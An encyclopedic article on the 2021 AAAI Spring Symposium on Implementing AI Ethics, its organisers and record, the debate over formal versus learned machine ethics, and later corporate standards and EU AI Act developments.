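# Implementing AI Ethics: the AAAI Spring Symposium of March 2021

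## The symposium: its origins, organisers, sessions and surviving record

Implementing AI Ethics was a symposium on turning published ethical principles for artificial intelligence into working software, company practice and public rules. It took place online from 22 to 24 March 2021, as one of ten symposia in that year's Spring Symposium Series of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society of AI researchers. Between seventy and a hundred academics, students, software practitioners, policymakers, technology providers and people from standards organisations took part.

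Nearly everything on record about the meeting itself comes from two short accounts. Three of its organisers, Anand Rao, Vivek Nallur and Steven Greidinger, wrote one as their part of a joint report on the whole series by Adler, Amato and colleagues in AAAI's online magazine. Marija Slavkovik, a participant and associate professor in AI at the University of Bergen, wrote the other, *AAAI 2021 Spring Symposium on Implementing AI Ethics* (2021), which AIhub published a month after the event. The calls for participation describe what the organisers had intended.

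### A small meeting, moved online

AAAI's spring symposia are working meetings, much smaller than the society's annual conference. Its call for the 2021 series said that each symposium usually has 40 to 75 participants, who are expected to attend only that one, so the same group stays together for two and a half days. The standard timetable has four ninety-minute sessions on Monday, four on Tuesday and two on Wednesday morning. Slavkovik says that, unlike at a conference, people talk with one another instead of being talked at.

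AAAI runs the series in cooperation with Stanford University's computer science department, and participants normally meet at Stanford. When AAAI accepted the proposal for this symposium, Nallur announced it with the hope that everyone could meet face to face. Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, AAAI moved the whole series online.

### AI ethics, machine ethics and "implementing"

Two related terms used at the meeting are easy to confuse. The older is machine ethics, which Slavkovik defines, following a 2005 AAAI symposium, as the field concerned with how machines, both software and hardware, behave towards human users and other machines. Philosophers in the field ask which ethical theories machines should implement, if any, while computer scientists ask how to automate moral reasoning.

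AI ethics is a later and broader field than machine ethics. In her AIhub article, Slavkovik treats it as an umbrella term for research on how to ensure that AI has a "nonnegative ethical footprint on society". Some of that research aims to keep AI under adequate human oversight, including work on accountability, transparency, explainability, fairness and privacy. The rest, which includes machine ethics, aims to build AI that can itself behave as its users and the society around it would want. Slavkovik adds that not everyone considers machine ethics part of AI ethics.

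The organisers did not distinguish between AI ethics and machine ethics either. They put "AI ethics" in the title, but in the description that AAAI posted they invited anyone interested in "concrete implementations of machine ethics". A participant could reasonably have expected a meeting about moral reasoning in software or one about company policy, and the symposium covered both subjects.

The word "Implementing" in the title reflects the situation in early 2021, when AI principles were already plentiful. These are short statements of values, such as fairness and accountability, published by companies, governments and professional bodies. McAlee's *Ethics in Action Panel* cites the UN Secretary-General's Roadmap on Digital Cooperation for a count of more than 160 sets of AI ethics and governance principles worldwide. It reports on a panel that addressed much the same problem as the symposium,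 the Notre Dame Technology Ethics Lab's *Ethics in Action* (2021), which met five weeks later under the subtitle "Moving from Principles to Practice in Technology Ethics". The speakers included Francesca Rossi of IBM, who was about to become AAAI's president.

With that many lists in circulation, attention had moved to operationalising them, or turning each principle into specific requirements, procedures, tools or checks that someone must carry out. An engineer cannot act on a principle of transparency, for instance, until somebody decides what to document, for whom, and who will check it.

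### The organisers and their call

Six people organised the symposium. Nallur, an assistant professor of computer science at University College Dublin, works on machine ethics. ADAPT, an Irish research centre, lists among Nallur's research questions how to ensure that machines that are individually ethical do not produce unethical behaviour together. Graham Finlay was also at University College Dublin, and Virginia Dignum was at Umeå University in Sweden. The other three worked outside universities. Kay Firth-Butterfield was at the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting. Rao was Global AI Lead at PwC, the accounting and consulting firm, and Greidinger was founder and chief executive of Timely Data Science.

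Nallur (2020) circulated the *Call for Participation* on an academic mailing list on 6 November 2020. It asked prospective participants to send a brief of one or two pages by the end of that month, describing their interest in the topic, what they would contribute, and any relevant publications, implementations or policy work. The organisers did not ask for full papers, although other symposia in the series did. According to the descriptions that AAAI posted, the symposium on combining machine learning with knowledge engineering called for peer-reviewed papers of up to twelve pages and promised to publish them. A brief suits people who have something to say about AI ethics but have not written a paper, such as civil servants or compliance managers, though it leaves much less to publish afterwards.

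In the same description the organisers called the ethics of AI "a collaborative, bottom-up exercise". They wanted technical, legal, philosophical and sociological approaches side by side, and did not want a closed venue in which people discussed only how to optimise particular functions. They proposed five topics for discussion:

- when an ethical system can take the form of an algorithm, and how particular philosophies of ethics differ once a machine implements them
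- what methods can guarantee or verify improved ethical behaviour, assuming algorithms are part of the solution
- how to ensure that the developers of AI systems act ethically
- what challenges and opportunities organisations meet in implementing ethical AI, and how they manage them
- what changes of policy, as regulation or as best practice inside companies, responsible use of AI will require

The first two questions belong to machine ethics. The other three are about people and institutions, and a programmer working on automated moral reasoning would not have been especially qualified to answer them.

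The organisers set ambitious objectives for a three-day meeting. They hoped to synthesise the key AI principles for wide adoption by individuals, companies and policymakers, and to turn those principles into concrete changes in governance, processes, skills and tools. They also wanted a research agenda for unsolved problems, such as how to reason about conflicts between values, and lasting collaboration between researchers, policymakers and executives. The meeting produced agendas but apparently no synthesised set of principles, since Rao, Nallur and Greidinger include none in their report.

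### The three days

The organisers devoted the first day and a half to what they called foundational sessions. In their section of Adler and colleagues, they group these sessions by theme and list the questions for each group.

The sessions on machine ethics and its automation, and the paper presentations, covered whether ethical behaviour can be expressed as rules, values, quantitative measures or regulations, and how to use existing technology to build AI that is safer and easier to interpret and explain. In the call, the organisers had also asked what follows from choosing each form. A rule can forbid an action outright, while a quantitative measure lets a machine weigh the action's harms against its benefits, so two programmers who start from the same value can build systems that behave differently.

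Another group of sessions covered AI principles, AI in the public sector, and standardisation and certification. Participants discussed how to balance conflicting principles and how to apply principles across industries and a range of decisions. Such conflicts are common. For example, a bank may need data on ethnicity to check whether a lending system treats ethnic groups fairly, but a privacy principle would discourage it from collecting that data. Participants also discussed safe and secure AI for military and public-sector use, how to develop national AI strategies, and what part regulation should play in them. They looked at which efforts at standards, certification and self-regulation already made high-level principles usable.

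Two further topics, enterprise AI and operationalising AI ethics, concerned large organisations. The questions were about the best practices and difficulties in implementing AI ethics inside such an organisation, and the top-down and end-to-end governance needed to ensure that it used AI responsibly.

Participants then moved to two working sessions, one on the research and policy agenda and one on the corporate agenda. They used shared online tools to gather everyone's input and discuss next steps. The final day had three summary sessions, one each for the research, policy and corporate agendas. During the three days, developers also presented AI systems that reason about ethics.

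### Where the two accounts differ

The organisers and Slavkovik agree on this outline but differ on attendance. The organisers report close to one hundred participants, while Slavkovik, in AIhub, reports more than seventy. Even the lower figure is near the top of AAAI's usual range. Both could be right if seventy-odd people were there at the start and others came and went, as people do at online events, but neither explains how they counted.

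The organisers give a total of twenty-six hours, whereas AAAI's standard timetable comes to fifteen. They count twelve foundational sessions on nine topics, then name eight, and then write of "these eight sessions". Slavkovik reports that some sessions ran in parallel versions, one for the American time zone and one for the European, which probably explains some of these discrepancies. If four of the eight sessions ran in two versions, that makes twelve. Adding the two working sessions and the three summaries makes seventeen, which at AAAI's standard ninety minutes each would last twenty-five and a half hours. On this reading, the figure of twenty-six hours covers the whole programme, and a participant who kept to one time zone would have attended about twenty. This is only a reconstruction from the arithmetic, and it does not explain the ninth topic.

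Slavkovik calls the idea of parallel sessions well-intentioned but regrets it, because the participants rarely met as a whole group. That was a loss for a meeting meant to bring people from different professions into one discussion. The organisers write of participants from around the world "interacting, questioning, discussing" and do not mention the problem.

The two accounts also differ in emphasis. The organisers list topics, questions and outcomes, but name no speakers. Slavkovik says the discussions covered machine ethics, the values that should concern AI ethics, and policy, and she mentions companies only when describing the closing summaries. The only speaker she names is the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, whose remarks opened the meeting. Because three of the organisers wrote one account and an enthusiastic participant wrote the other, they are good evidence for what people discussed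 but weaker evidence for how well the discussion went.

### The missing papers

The symposium included paper presentations, which the organisers list among the sessions without giving titles, authors or a number. Slavkovik told her readers to look out for a report in AAAI's magazine and a special issue of extended abstracts from the participants. The report appeared, but brief searches of the web and preprint archives found no special issue, no programme and no paper that names the symposium as its venue. The special issue may still exist. Nallur's call gave the address of a separate symposium website, where a programme would most likely have been posted.

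Part of the explanation is that AAAI stopped providing proceedings in 2019 and left the job to the organisers of each symposium, according to Robophilosophy's *AI and Society*. Some of the 2021 organisers took it on. In Adler and colleagues, the knowledge-engineering group reports a volume of CEUR Workshop Proceedings, an open-access series, and the survival-prediction group (which works on statistical models of the time until an event such as death or relapse) promises its papers in the *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research*. Rao, Nallur and Greidinger name no outlet. The only follow-up they describe is a channel on Slack, the group-messaging service, where participants could continue the discussion and perhaps meet regularly.

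Earlier AAAI meetings on the subject left a fuller record. AAAI published the papers of its 2005 Fall Symposium on Machine Ethics as a technical report, and Slavkovik traces much of the later work in machine ethics to the discussions there. She saw a similar mix of participants and structure of discussion in the 2021 symposium, though she does not count it as a direct descendant, and she expected good ideas to follow from it too. Between the two meetings, the spring symposia at Stanford included ones on ethical and moral considerations in non-human agents (2016), AI for the social good (2017), and ethics, safety and trustworthiness in intelligent agents (2018). AAAI made the whole 2018 volume free to read in the summer of 2021.

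A year after Implementing AI Ethics, a symposium in the 2022 spring series took up the narrower problem of how to measure an AI system's competence at ethical reasoning. This was close to the 2021 organisers' question about methods for verifying improved ethical behaviour. The 2022 organisers posted video of some of the talks and a timetable naming the speakers, including Will Fleisher, who spoke on the uses and limitations of statistical criteria of fairness.

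## The case for building ethical reasoning into machines

The organisers asked whether ethical behaviour can be put into rules or numbers. The question was practical, because some participants had been building software on the assumption that it can. Adler and colleagues do not name these systems, but they list the methods presented: logical, Bayesian, optimisation and game-theoretic. Roughly, a logical system derives what is permitted from stated rules, and a Bayesian one revises probabilities as evidence comes in. An optimiser searches for the option with the best score, and a game-theoretic system works out what each party will do given what the others may do.

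The developers wanted to put ethical reasoning systems into robots, vehicles and other autonomous machines to make them operate safely and follow ethical rules. Researchers also discussed adding "ethics analysis engines" to office software that helps manage salespeople, support budgeting and personnel decisions in companies and governments, or fight government corruption. The office uses are probably easier to start with, since a person can review a budget recommendation before anyone acts on it.

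The meeting produced a research agenda with four items: modelling socio-technical systems (a technology together with the people, organisations and rules around it), formally verifiable systems, ethical optimisation, and techniques for trade-offs. Slavkovik explains in AIhub that this is hard because automating a choice requires somebody to formalise and measure many features of the options, the situation and the trade-offs, whereas human common sense has usually been enough to make the right choice.

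A lift that will not move with its doors open needs no moral reasoning, because its designers settled the matter in advance. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, argue that this becomes harder as machines enter more changeable and uncertain surroundings, where designers cannot work out the ethics of every possible action beforehand. This has led to a perceived need for machines that reason explicitly about right and wrong while they run.

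The symposium's record contains no explanation of how such a machine would work, but Nallur, one of the organisers, has since helped to provide one. *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics*, a 2023 preprint, sets out three approaches and debates them. Nallur wrote it with Louise Dennis, a computer scientist at the University of Manchester, and Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State. The preprint does not mention the symposium, and there is no record of whether Nallur's co-authors attended.

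### Bringsjord and Govindarajulu: prove that the action is permitted

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu start from the claim that any artificial agent that is at once powerful, autonomous and intelligent is dangerous. Their remedy has four steps:

1. Choose an ethical theory, such as a form of utilitarianism, and a code for the particular domain, such as the Nuremberg Code on medical experiments. Write both in a formal language that has symbols for knowing, believing, intending and being obliged.
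2. Automate the reasoning. A theorem prover called ShadowProver searches for a proof that an action is obligatory, permitted or forbidden.
3. Build this reasoning into the machine's operating system.
4. Install the whole in a robot or other agent, whose actions are then the conclusions of proofs.

A second program can check each proof by comparing every inference with a list of permitted patterns. The third step matters for security. *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) describes the alternative as adding safeguards above the operating system that restrict only the obviously dangerous functions. Engineers can do that quickly, but it leaves room for tampering and for unethical behaviour they did not foresee.

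Their example is a freight yard staffed entirely by robots and run by an imaginary company, trAIn Inc. The company has chosen the doctrine of double effect to govern the robots. This principle, which goes back to Aquinas, defines when someone may do something that has both good and bad effects. In the example, a runaway train is about to smash five robots. Another robot can flip a switch to send the train down a different track, where it will destroy one robot.

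The position paper only sketches the reasoning, but *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) gives the conditions in full, and they can be applied to the yard example. The action must not be forbidden in itself, and flipping a switch is not. The net benefit must exceed a set threshold. The 2017 simulations count each death as −1 and set the threshold at 0.5, so saving five people when one dies passes easily. The robot must also intend the good effect and not the bad one, and its goal is to save the five.

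Finally, the harm must not be the means to the good. The program tests this by deleting every statement that mentions the things involved in the harm and checking whether the good effect still follows. Without the sixth robot in the yard, flipping the switch would still save the five, so the robot at the switch may flip it. If the only way to stop the train were to push the sixth robot in front of it, the five could not be saved without that robot, so the doctrine forbids the push.

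Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulated the human version of both cases, with two people in the trolley's path, and got these two verdicts. Each simulation needed fewer than forty formulas, and the checks took about a second or less. They left out a further condition, that the agent would rather not have had to act at all, because it requires counterfactual reasoning, which is hard to automate. Their version also cannot handle uncertainty.

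*AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) proposes guns that lock when firing them would be wrong. In one simulation, an automated prover took less than a second to establish that an attacker's gun must lock, and in another it took three seconds to establish that the police officers' guns must not. These simulations show that the prover can reach such conclusions from facts the researchers had already written as formulas. Outside a simulation, a gun would have to get those facts from sensors, including what the person holding it intends.

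A machine's intentions also pose a difficulty. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that each must hit either a dog or a person, and each hits the dog. One has learned to like killing dogs, so it violates the doctrine even though it behaves the same as the other. Nobody can therefore verify compliance from behaviour alone. The checker needs access to the system's intentions and prohibitions, and they conclude that verification is impossible if the system is a complete black box.

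### Nallur: let the people affected choose the principle

Nallur doubts that a machine should be tied to one ethical theory, or even to one technique of reasoning. Technology is expensive to replace once people have adapted to it, so a machine that can switch between methods can adopt a better one later. He also wants machines to be able to break rules, as people sometimes do to benefit others, such as when a nurse ignores a protocol to help a patient. A machine that cannot break rules will sometimes do something everyone finds wrong because every principle recommends it.

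But if a machine can choose between principles, something has to guide the choice. Nallur proposes the preferences of the stakeholders, the people the decision affects. His example is a telepresence robot in elder care, which follows an elderly person with a camera and microphone so that relatives or caregivers can be present remotely. Suppose a caregiver asks to see the patient, who is in the bedroom and expects privacy. A robot reasoning from duties might keep the camera off because the patient has a right to privacy, while one reasoning from consequences might turn it on because checking on the patient could prevent harm.

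When the robot finds that its principles conflict, it looks up which one the stakeholders prefer in that kind of case and follows it. Nallur reports that, according to medical experts and caregivers, the value that should come first depends on specific, measurable facts about the case. A high risk of falling might be one such fact.

This makes the robot predictable to the people around it, which is an advantage over letting it pick a principle by itself. But the patient and the caregiver are both stakeholders, and their disagreement created the dilemma. The position paper has no general rule for whose preference wins. Nallur also concedes that a machine able to ignore one principle can ignore all of them, and suggests considering this when deciding how much autonomy to give it.

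### Dennis: check the reasoning, then check the facts

Dennis sees the amount of ethical reasoning a system needs as partly an engineering question. Some systems may need it in every decision, as Bringsjord and Govindarajulu want, while for others a separate module that vets proposed actions may be enough. In every case, somebody has to test the claim that the system reasons ethically.

Dennis recommends formal verification where the stakes are high. This means checking mathematically that a system, or a model of it, has a precisely stated property, such as "whenever there is a fire, the house tries to evacuate" for a smart home. One method describes the system in logic and proves that the property φ follows from the description ψ, written ψ → φ. The other method, model checking, builds a model M of everything the system could do and uses a program to search all of it for a case in which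 φ fails. If there is none, M satisfies φ, written M ⊨ φ. Dennis allows that model checking is in a sense a kind of testing, since it covers only a finite number of states, but it is exhaustive within the model.

The smart home was a real prototype, and it failed. Dennis and Fisher had programmed it with the doctrine of double effect and a few facts: people can see if the lights are on or it is daytime, and if the house attempts an evacuation when people can see, they leave and are then safe. Safety was worth +10, and having the lights on was worth −1 because it uses electricity.

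At night the sensible plan is to turn on the lights and evacuate, for a total of +9. The house would not carry it out because people could get out only with the lights on. This made a bad effect (−1) the means to a good one (+10), which the doctrine forbids however large the benefit. The plan also broke the rule against intending anything harmful, since switching on the lights means intending them to be lit, which counted as the bad effect. A test in daylight would not have found the problem, because nobody needs the lights then.

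Each step in the reasoning was correct, but the −1 was assigned to the lights being on when it should have been assigned to a side effect, the consumption of electricity. That consumption is neither intended nor a means to anything, so with the −1 assigned to it, the house can evacuate. The developers could not at first agree on a solution, but Dennis and Fisher now lean towards this one.

They conclude from this that a system is not correct by construction just because the people concerned can read and approve its values, as some researchers hold it is. Each entry in the smart home's list looks harmless, and many people would have approved the list without noticing that the home would leave a family in a fire. The same could happen with the preferences that Nallur wants his robots to consult.

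Dennis and Fisher therefore check whether the program applies its ethical theory correctly and whether its rules are the right ones. They test the rules on scenarios with a known answer. In earlier work with Slavkovik and another colleague, they considered an uncrewed aircraft that must make an emergency landing, with up to four options: an empty field, a field with people in it, a field under power lines and an empty road. The model checker went through every combination of available options and confirmed, for instance, that the aircraft would choose the road only if no empty field was available. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to systems whose rules change with their surroundings, so that a checker can confirm that key stakeholder values hold in every context.

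This is the most developed answer to the symposium's call for formally verifiable systems, but it still depends on someone thinking of the right property to check.

### Do artificial moral agents exist, and can one theory come first?

Nallur and colleagues had good reason to call their position "partially synthesized." Bringsjord and Govindarajulu hold that artificial moral agents, machines that make moral decisions themselves, already exist, and they present this as a theorem. They define an artificial agent as anything that turns perceptions into actions, and a moral agent as one capable of the four steps. Following the AI pioneer John McCarthy, they treat free will as a matter of what a system could do in its circumstances, even if its programming determines that it will not. The conclusion follows from these definitions and the systems they have built.

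Dennis and Nallur accept that the conclusion follows from the definitions, but doubt that the definitions capture what most people mean by a moral agent. They are open to such agents in future. Many philosophers would add that a moral agent must be conscious. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu agree that machines cannot have conscious experience, but credit their own machines with "cognitive consciousness", which they define formally. The remaining dispute is mostly about which definition to use, and a theorem cannot settle that. The choice also makes little practical difference, because all four agree that people may not hand their own moral responsibility to a machine, whether or not it counts as a moral agent. Bryson had denied at the symposium that responsibility can apply to machines at all.

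Whether designers can choose an ethical theory first matters more. In the freight yard, a utilitarian robot might well push the sixth robot onto the track, while one that follows double effect may not, so whoever chooses the theory decides what happens. Nallur objects that more than one principle usually applies in real ethical problems, and that there may never be a deterministic way to choose between them. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu admit that, as far as they can tell, any two of the main theories are inconsistent, and that they have no finished solution.

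Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, avoid choosing a single theory by requiring every planned action to pass several tests, drawn from principles of generalisation, autonomy and utility, although someone still had to select those principles. Nallur's argument on this question seems stronger, at least for machines that deal with people. A freight yard without humans is about the most favourable case for choosing one theory, since its owner can simply decide.

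### Can machine learning carry ethical principles?

In their position paper, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu claim that it is mathematically impossible to automate machine ethics by machine learning alone, in which a program extracts patterns from data instead of following rules that someone wrote. They argue that ethical principles are declarative statements, such as "it is impermissible to steal", and that to apply one, a machine must take account of circumstances that have never occurred before and so appear in no data about the past. They also say that a computer cannot genuinely learn a principle like double effect, which they had called an open question in 2017.

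Kim and colleagues also reject learning alone, but their reason is that how people behave does not establish how they ought to behave. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for example, learned from Twitter users and was soon repeating their racism. Kim and colleagues would therefore use logic for the principles and machine learning only to judge the facts, including facts about what people prefer. Dennis is less strict and thinks learned ethics may be enough in some settings, given suitable training data.

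The claim has since been tested on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text. Developers now often govern these models with principles written in ordinary language, sometimes called a constitution. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), researchers wrote new multiple-choice questions whose answers depend on such a document. A strong model that was given the constitution correctly answered 98.3% of a 240-question sample, including all of the hardest questions. Small models that the researchers had trained scored about 67%.

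That is hard to reconcile with the impossibility argument. The constitution consists of declarative statements, and a learned system applied them, without a theorem prover, to questions that were not in any training data. Kim and colleagues' point about "is" and "ought" still holds, since the principles did not come from observed behaviour. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu could also fairly reply that people wrote the constitution, so this is not machine learning *alone*. But they would then be conceding that a learned system can use principles once it has them in plain English, without the formal language of the four steps.

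Open-ended dilemmas are a harder test than questions with a fixed answer. For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 specialists in moral philosophy wrote more than 23,000 criteria for judging how a model reasons about 1,000 scenarios. Fourteen models, including GPT-5, met an average of 81% of the criteria on avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those on weighing considerations against each other logically. When researchers told the models which ethical theory to use, they averaged about 65% on Kantian and utilitarian reasoning and 57% on contractarianism, which grounds morality in agreements between self-interested people. Scores on virtue ethics ranged from 28% to 75%. A company that took the first of the four steps by naming a theory in a prompt would therefore get uneven results.

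Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think these figures understate what the models can do. When they asked models to write the criteria, as the philosophers had, three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. They also found 44% of the human criteria too specific by *MoReBench*'s own standard, and rewriting these raised the average score from 71% to 89%. Looser criteria are easier to meet, so the higher scores alone are weak evidence. The criteria-writing result is stronger evidence and makes it hard to argue that the models fail to notice what matters morally.

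A model that detects morally relevant details may still judge unreliably. Zhu and Lazar limit their conclusion to structured dilemmas, and cite work in which irrelevant emotional detail shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. Such detail would not affect a theorem prover unless someone had written it into the formulas. Explicit principles also seem to help language models. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study of twelve models in which prompts based on value systems and ethical theories improved accuracy and coherence. This favours some mixture of learning and stated principles, which Bringsjord and Govindarajulu said in February 2021 they would welcome.

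Learning has not supplied a guarantee of ethical behavior. Principles in ordinary language leave room for interpretation, and *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that this gives discretion to the people or models who judge whether an answer complies. Asking a language model about its intentions does not reliably reveal its inner workings either, because, as Govindarajulu and Bringsjord pointed out, this depends on the model's honesty. Dennis and Fisher accept that formal verification of purely learned systems may be beyond current methods, and that developers must rely on testing instead.

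Testing may be enough for a chatbot that gives advice, but the four authors' joint recommendation still looks right for a machine that acts on its own where a mistake could kill someone. They recommended using formal reasoning where possible and adding testing, consultation with stakeholders and monitoring after release, because formal reasoning can start from the wrong facts. They meant this to cover most current applications with ethical impact, which now seems too broad given how well language models handle principles that nobody has translated into logic.

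## The case for placing the duties on organisations and regulators

Joanna Bryson opened the symposium by arguing that trust and responsibility are relations among people, although people often apply both words to machines. In her example, as Slavkovik recounts it in AIhub, shoppers who believe the sell-by date on a milk carton are trusting the system of certification, consumer protection and quality control behind it, not the carton. If AI is like the carton, most of the work of implementing AI ethics falls to the companies that build and buy AI and to the authorities that supervise them.

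### Bryson's argument in full

Bryson (2020), in *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, makes this argument at greater length for lawyers, starting from the word "artificial". People make artificial things and by default are responsible for them. This remains true of machine learning, because even when a program finds its own patterns in data, somebody chose the data and the algorithm, decided how to test the system and judged when it was ready for release. Developers can document all of these decisions, and the law can require them to.

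Some AI professionals object that such systems are too complex for anyone to explain. Bryson replies that an auditor examining a company looks for records, or perhaps witnesses, showing that people followed the proper procedures, and never asks how the employees' synapses work. Similarly, a government can regulate cycling in traffic without fully understanding the physics of torque. Computers make the auditor's job easier, since they can keep logs that would be too tedious to keep on paper.

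Bryson also argues that the law exists mainly to dissuade people from doing wrong, and that its penalties work because people dread losing social standing and years of a finite life. A programmer can easily write "Don't put me in jail!" into a machine but cannot program that dread. Bryson imagines fitting a robot with a bomb that goes off if its camera sees nobody for ten minutes. The robot would carry on as before unless someone also changed its program, although an onlooker might suppose that it was now terrified of solitude. An AI that took the blame for its owner would be "the ultimate shell company", because the penalty would fall on something that cannot mind it. Bryson therefore holds that AI can be reliable but not trustworthy, and that consumers and governments should always be able to find out who is responsible for a system.

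The point about punishment seems sound however capable machines become, because fining the owner also gives them a reason to fix the machine. The point about records is more optimistic. A complete log shows what the developers did and when, but they can follow every procedure and still release a harmful system.

Bryson's further claim, that aligning autonomous machines with human values is probably a misguided aim, is easier to challenge. She argues that machines should instead carry out and record their operators' changeable intentions, because powerful people could use values enforced by technology against anyone they consider a threat or unimportant. But an autonomous machine will have to make choices that its operator had no intentions about. Dennis and Fisher's uncrewed aircraft, for instance, needs a rule for choosing where to come down, regardless of who is responsible for the crash.

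Bryson concedes that any artefact contains implicit values. It is surely better for developers to write those values down and check them, and much of machine ethics tries to do this. That work conflicts with placing the duties on organisations and regulators only if a company uses its machine's ethical reasoning as an excuse for its own conduct, which Nallur and his co-authors also rule out.

### The corporate agenda

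A company that accepts responsibility still has to decide what its staff should do differently. Adler and colleagues summarise the symposium's corporate agenda as covering governance, training for staff and customers, development processes and tools, and the sharing of best practices and benchmarks. Customers need training because even a well-made system can do harm if they misread its output. A firm needs shared benchmarks to tell whether its product's error rate is normal.

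Slavkovik reports that participants saw a gap between agreeing on guidelines and putting them into practice at every level of an organisation. For example, a board might endorse fairness while the product team has no time scheduled to test for it.

The IEEE, an international professional body for engineers, has a standard that addresses this problem, IEEE 7000-2021. *Implementing AI Ethics* (Agbese, Khan and Mohanani, 2023), a study of software managers that shares the symposium's title, describes how the standard should work. Staff from top management down to the project teams use ethical guidelines to identify what matters about a planned system to the people it affects. They rank these values with management's agreement and turn them into tasks for the system's developers. Executives set expectations and check the results. But the standard is voluntary, and the study cites research in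 which product teams rarely raised ethical requirements with executives unless a law, such as a privacy law, was involved.

ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, follows older standards for quality management. An organisation sets a policy on AI, assigns roles, assesses risks, audits itself and corrects what it finds, and an outside auditor can certify that it does so. The certificate covers how the organisation manages AI rather than the systems it produces, so a certified company can still sell a bad system, although it should find out sooner.

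The European Union's main AI law, the AI Act, has been in force since August 2024 and makes parts of the corporate agenda compulsory, including staff training. The original Act required organisations that provide or use AI systems to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy". In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, softened this duty because of the burden on smaller firms. Organisations must now take measures to support literacy, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A company could probably comply by offering a fairly basic course.

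Participants also saw the disconnect in procurement. A company that buys an AI system cannot apply its own principles to training data it has never seen, or guard against a fault the seller has not disclosed. The AI Act addresses this for high-risk systems, a legal category that includes software for sorting job applications, scoring exams and assessing credit. The seller of such a system must have a written agreement with its component suppliers about the information and technical access they will provide.

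A company that turns a bought-in tool into a high-risk system takes over the legal duties for it. The original seller must then share documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing. However, the European Parliament and Council exempted sellers who have clearly specified that nobody is to change the tool into a high-risk system. Many sellers will presumably include this condition in their terms.

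### The policy agenda and the word "transparency"

Adler and colleagues describe a policy agenda for rethinking the range of regulation "from self-governance to regulatory sandboxes", building public trust in AI, and creating global institutions to monitor national efforts on AI ethics. Slavkovik reports that standardisation and certification took up much of the discussion. Participants also asked who can identify undesirable behaviour in software, and what support those people need to address it.

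The aim of building public trust is hard to reconcile with Bryson's opening remarks. A government can raise trust in AI by advertising, without making any system safer. On the milk-carton view, it should build institutions that deserve trust and let public confidence follow. The European Commission's *AI Act* page also describes the law as a way to ensure that Europeans can trust AI, but the law at least includes parts of the certification system that Bryson described.

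Participants found that they lacked the concepts to describe the ethical effects of AI. Slavkovik gives the example of "transparency", which people use to mean a quality that an algorithm should have, a value they want in society, and the amount of information about a system that different regulators can inspect. Bryson divides transparency by purpose. A court needs to know who is to blame, users need to know enough to protect their own interests, and developers need enough detail to debug the system.

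Suppose a company sells a chatbot that interviews and ranks job applicants in the EU, and has published a principle that its AI is transparent. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) describes rules that have applied since August 2026 and should make it easier for people to recognise when they are dealing with AI. Applicants therefore need a notice that they are dealing with an AI system.

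If the chatbot runs on a general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT, the model's developer has a separate duty to disclose how it trained the model. That duty began to apply in August 2025 (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*). From December 2027 the company selling the chatbot will also need technical documentation that allows the authorities to judge whether the chatbot complies with the rules for high-risk systems.

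An engineer told only to "make it transparent" could reasonably produce a one-sentence notice, which is enough for an applicant, or several hundred pages of documentation, which would help an inspector. The notice would be useless to the inspector, and most applicants would learn nothing from the documentation.

### What the EU has built and what it has postponed

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a month after the symposium. It had published a white paper on the subject in February 2020, and nothing suggests that the meeting influenced the law. Still, EU policy now includes measures from across the range that participants discussed, and some that go beyond it. These measures range from the voluntary AI Pact, through which the Commission invites companies to comply with the Act's key obligations, to the Act's bans on nine practices, including social scoring and emotion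 recognition in workplaces and schools.

In a regulatory sandbox, a developer and a national authority agree on a plan to develop and test an innovative system for a limited time, with safeguards, before it goes on sale. The plan can include supervised tests in real-world conditions. Data protection authorities take part if the system processes personal data. Ideally, the developer learns what the law requires while changes are still cheap, and the regulator learns how the technology behaves.

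Article 57 of the original Act required every member state to have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2026, alone or jointly with other countries. The European Parliament and Council have moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. They have also allowed the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the most advanced models, to open a sandbox at EU level, with priority access for smaller companies.

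The lawmakers also postponed the rules for high-risk systems. For uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, they moved the date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside regulated products, such as equipment for robot-assisted surgery, the rules will apply from 2 August 2028. They explained that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities.

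According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the European standards bodies in May 2023 for standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, and were still developing the rest.

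The delay matters because the Act presumes that a system meets its requirements if it conforms to harmonised standards listed in the EU's *Official Journal*. Without such standards, a company has to decide for itself what counts as adequate accuracy, for example, and the authorities may disagree. Participants who spent much of the policy discussion on standardisation had identified a real bottleneck.

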